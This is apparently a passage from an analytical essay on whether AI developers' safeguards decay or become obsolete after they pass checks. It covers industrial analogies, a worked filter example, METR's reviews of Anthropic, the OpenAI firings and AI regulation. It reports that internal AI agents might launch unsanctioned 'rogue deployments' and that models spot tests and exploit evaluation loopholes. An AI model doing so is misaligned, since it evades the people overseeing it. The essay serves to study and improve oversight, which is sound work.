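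Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still described a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He argued that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt safer practices, since job candidates often choose Anthropic for a particular practice and other companies then copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that this happens but considered the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate". He also argued that Anthropic, by leading, draws other companies into a faster race.

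The delay is evidence against the simplest prediction about decay, that a developer under competitive pressure will always do the minimum. In this instance, Anthropic slowed down even though it had removed its duty to pause nine months earlier. But the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and nobody can yet say whether it will keep the 14-day wait when a rival releases a better model.

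### Whether any case is decay

No public case clearly meets the definition of decay. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 come closest. The company fell short of its testing rule and then relaxed it, which would count as decay if staff had previously kept to the schedule. But the delay was only three days, and the test methods may have been missing from the start.

Anthropic openly removed its pause commitment, which had never been tested because the company had activated ASL-3 in time and changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. OpenAI did face the condition in its framework, and it slowed down. The Hugging Face break-in revealed a serious failure of containment, but the models had become more capable, so the same sandbox could have become inadequate even if staff ran it as before.

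This lack of cases is only weak evidence that safeguards have held up. By the end of November 2026, the ASL-3 safeguards had been in place for about 18 months and OpenAI's new monitoring for only a few months, and nobody has published repeated measurements of either. The public record could look the same even if one in five safeguards had weakened in that time.

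## Whether the industrial evidence applies to AI developers

Since no AI developer has yet provided a clear case of decay, the reason to expect one is an argument by analogy with other industries:

1. Adherence to a safety practice tends to fall between checks.
2. It falls further where detection is unlikely and a firm can gain on its rivals by cutting the practice.
3. AI developers are racing one another and face few outside checks.
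4. Safeguards that once met a threshold will therefore weaken unless something renews them.

### Testing the argument

The first premise has good support from drug plants and ISO-certified medical-device makers, whose compliance fell over time. Decay is not inevitable, since compliance held up through three survey cycles at the larger Abu Dhabi hospital, and injuries stayed down for at least five years at California's randomly inspected workplaces. But many workplace hazards have a physical remedy that stays in place, whereas staff have to repeat much of the work behind an AI safeguard. The premise probably holds for repeated tasks such as trying new attacks on the safeguard, reviewing which customers are exempt from it and following up its alerts.

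The second premise combines a well-supported claim, that the chance of detection affects adherence, with a doubtful one, that adherence falls faster under competition. Gujarat's polluting plants cut their emissions once honest auditors made detection likely. But nobody has measured whether adherence falls faster in more competitive markets, and the airline studies found only modest links between thin profits and accidents. AI developers can also raise billions from investors, so they can afford to maintain a filter, while a struggling maker of generic drugs may not be able to afford its safety practices. The best reply is that a racing firm is short of time, not money, and may ignore a penalty that would deter a firm competing on price, but this argument is theoretical and no industrial data confirm it.

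There is direct evidence that developers are racing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) attributes recent leaps in AI partly to competition, and lists rivalry and the profit motive among the obstacles to slowing down. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails showed executives calling for faster model testing. The emails are evidence of pressure, but they don't show that OpenAI had once tested more carefully.

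Developers have also sometimes resisted the pressure. OpenAI shelved a model, and Anthropic delayed training. Both decisions were voluntary, and both companies are among the leading developers, which can most easily absorb a short delay. On outside checks, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary, although a few governments had begun to make some of them compulsory. Outsiders have gained more access since then.

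The conclusion that safeguards "will weaken" is too strong. The premises show only that some safeguards at some developers will probably weaken without renewal, especially safeguards that depend on repeated human work. They don't show how fast, because AI developers work too differently from drug plants for a rate measured at the plants to apply.

### Reasons to expect less decay

AI developers test each major model before release, so their checks come more often than in most industries. In the earlier illustrative model of decay, quarterly instead of yearly visits would raise average adherence from 82% to about 91%.

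That benefit depends on what each evaluation covers. Testing whether a new model can help someone make a weapon does not show whether staff still review the list of customers exempt from the filters. The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

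There are also very few firms to watch. The FDA covers more than 4,000 drug plants, while Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A few capable evaluators could follow all of them. Journalists and researchers already do, but they mostly see published policies and incidents, and a safeguard can lapse without a change in policy or an incident. Exposure may also harm a developer less than it would an airline. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Associated Press that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

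The third reason is that some safeguards are software, which runs without anyone having to stay alert or remember it. An AI developer's classifiers should keep running even if the work around them slips, just as a firewall in payment security keeps running when quarterly scans are missed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, lists both software and ongoing human work among its ASL-3 protections. People have to keep attacking the classifiers to find weaknesses, pay outsiders who report others, and decide which trusted users are exempt. Managers can also switch the software off, for example to free computing power, and a log entry may be the only record.

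### Safeguards that become obsolete

A guard bolted onto a saw keeps working because the saw stays the same. AI models change after they pass a check, and so do the people trying to misuse them. A safeguard can therefore become inadequate even though staff run it exactly as they did at the milestone. This is obsolescence, and it differs from decay because adherence has not fallen. For a filter that screens users' requests, the two combine as

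protection = a × e

where *a* is the share of dangerous requests that the filter screens as required, and *e* is the share of those it stops. Decay lowers *a* and obsolescence lowers *e*.

Most of the industrial evidence concerns decay, since a tablet's recipe or an aircraft's jackscrew changes little between inspections. Payment security, where thieves adapt, and medical devices that use machine learning are closer parallels to AI development. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the FDA handles devices that change after it authorises them. A manufacturer can use a "predetermined change control plan" to cover later changes, and the agency collects reports of harm once the device is in use. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, most of them narrow systems for tasks such as reading scans, and none generative. An AI developer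 would find a predetermined change control plan much harder to write, because it often cannot predict what a new version of a general model will be able to do.

Anthropic partly recognises the problem in its policy. The company promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but says it cannot make "guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". The protection this promise provides depends on how Anthropic measures robustness. Classifiers that still stop every attack known in May 2025 could give much less protection against the attacks of 2027.

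AI developers also write their own requirements. A drug company that finds its cleaning process inadequate has to improve it, because the company cannot change the FDA's rules. An AI developer that finds a safeguard inadequate can either strengthen it or relax the requirement, and relaxing the requirement is usually cheaper.

Staff may also use a model for weeks or months before the company releases it, so a check at release comes too late for some risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of at each release,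 which is better suited to risks from internal use.

Anthropic's policy also requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. The 30 days run from that decision, even if staff began using the model earlier.

### One filter over six months

Suppose a developer releases a model in January with a filter that must screen every request and stop at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous ones, and the filter meets both requirements. The table shows invented figures for the filter over six months, assuming that dangerous requests are spread evenly across the traffic.

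| Months since release | What happens | Requests screened (*a*) | Dangerous requests stopped when screened (*e*) | Dangerous requests stopped overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The filter passes its test | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | A few attackers find new wordings | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | An update lets the model read longer files, which the filter handles badly | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | Attackers share a reliable trick online | 100% | 80% | 80% |
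| 4 | The sales team exempts a large customer, against the rules | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 5 | Engineers bypass the filter at busy times | 85% | 78% | 66% |
| 6 | The developer retrains the filter on recent attacks | 85% | 94% | 80% |

At release, 50 of every 1,000 dangerous requests get through. After five months, about 337 do. If the filter still screened every request, 220 would get through, so obsolescence accounts for 170 of the increase and decay for the other 117.

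Repeating January's test would give 95% in each of the first five months, because the test contains only January's attacks and doesn't cover the customers who bypass the filter. Retraining the filter in the sixth month fixes its obsolescence against newer attacks, but not the decay caused by customers bypassing it. The filter now stops 94% of the dangerous requests it screens but only 80% of all dangerous requests, and attackers who find the unscreened route will get much more than 20% of theirs through.

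To see all this, the developer would need both to check logs for the share of requests the filter screened and to have skilled testers try new attacks to measure how many dangerous requests it still stops.

### External review at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described. An honest and complete list would be the best public evidence of decay at any developer, although Anthropic decides which cases are noteworthy. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked. This review has much the same limitation as an airline audit that checks the task cards but not the aircraft.

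The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the public version omits too much. The trust can also ask for a review in other cases. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, which makes compulsory review more likely, but the company could still argue that no current model qualifies.

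The rules on independence are stricter than those for an ISO auditor. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. Its reviewers must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. They receive a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because later evidence supported it.

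But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August, so the reviewers could test the report's reasoning but not whether staff were doing what it described in their daily work. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

### METR's November assessment

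METR gained much deeper access for its next study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the analysis.

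The study shows how much a threshold decision can depend on judgment. METR's main estimate matched the doubling that Anthropic's threshold requires, but METR said 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have been surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described AI's effect on its research as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

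METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November, five days after METR published, that it had met the threshold. If METR's suspicion was right, the models had by then been past the threshold for almost four months. The day before the announcement, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. The outside assessment may have hastened Anthropic's decision, but the order of events does not prove this, because the company also had its own data and was preparing to list its shares.

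METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This concern is serious, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could intensify the race, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR itself said that readers had to trust its judgment more than was ideal.

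METR used records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It studied the pace of research, so it did not measure whether staff followed any safeguards.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand and decides what falls into them. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, and plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such work.

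Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that some of METR's people have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has disclosed these ties. It also admitted in its report on the four developers that its need for good relations affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

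METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it isn't merely a friendly reviewer. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority, because an AI developer can dismiss its reviewer and a bank cannot. Familiarity may also become a problem, as it seems to have at medical-device plants. METR could rotate its staff between developers, if the developers accept the risk to their secrets.

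### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from its employees, so it matters what employees think they are allowed to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

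The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company may have good reason to control which secrets it shares, even with an evaluator, and the researchers may have believed that they were doing what their job required. The messages, the written rules and OpenAI's treatment of other staff who did the same would help to settle the dispute. Whichever side is right, a colleague who does not know what staff are allowed to share now has reason to tell evaluators less. In the condition S > p × L, that lowers p, the chance that someone detects a lapse.

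Five weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. So the company does not object to METR itself, though it may want to choose how information reaches it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic and give evaluators the same access as employees. A written rule that states what staff may tell these assessors, and gives staff the right to speak to them in private, would remove much of the uncertainty.

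### Pledges and laws

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls to monitor their models, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports that nobody announced a means of enforcement and that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". In the two-firm game, a promise changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm loses something by breaking it. Audits could impose that loss if they are frequent and their results are public.

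California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require an independent audit. It protects safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but this protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

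The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 exceeded $5 million an hour, so that fine would equal less than 12 minutes of revenue. Bad publicity or several violations at once would cost more, but the fine alone would not deter a developer from dropping an expensive safeguard.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, creates an office to oversee developers, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

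The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to continuous oversight. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep assessing their models after release and to update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with duties in the EU's AI Act that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. If detection were reasonably likely, a fine that large could outweigh the savings from neglecting almost any single safeguard.

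The table compares these arrangements on the features that affected results in other industries.

| Arrangement | Who pays the checker | Notice | Frequency | Access | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | METR took no fee for its autumn study | Staff know the team is there | Continuous while the arrangement lasts | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Publicity |
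| Review under Anthropic's policy | Reviewer may not depend entirely on AI companies | Follows a scheduled report | When both conditions hold, or the trust asks | Nearly complete risk report | Publicity |
| EU code and AI Act | Public funds for officials; developers engage outside evaluators | Mostly scheduled reports | At least every six months for the most capable models | Officials can demand documents and access to models | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
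| California and New York laws | Public funds | No routine inspections | Yearly review of the framework, and after incidents | Published documents and reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeats in New York |

Authorities that can punish developers rely largely on information the developers send them, and the evaluators with the best access can't impose penalties. None of these arrangements provides for regular surprise checks. METR's team could make some, since it is already on site and could choose the days itself.

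### What auditors could check now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that check both whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to private information and would examine the company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal has four assurance levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. The first would be the baseline for frontier AI generally, and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind changes in the industry, the two ways audits of documents have failed elsewhere.

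Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have many standards to apply yet, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She would rather companies published more of their evidence so that outsiders can develop the standards.

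Her objection is strong for obsolescence, because judging whether a safeguard is still good enough requires a view of what the model and its attackers can do, but it is much weaker for decay. An auditor does not need a theory of AI risk to find out whether a filter was running, whether someone reviewed last month's exemptions, or whether staff answered an alert within 30 minutes. If a filter was off for 1% of the hours in a year, an auditor who checks 300 hours chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of those hours. This check relies on complete logs, so the auditor would also need to send some test requests and confirm that the logs record them.
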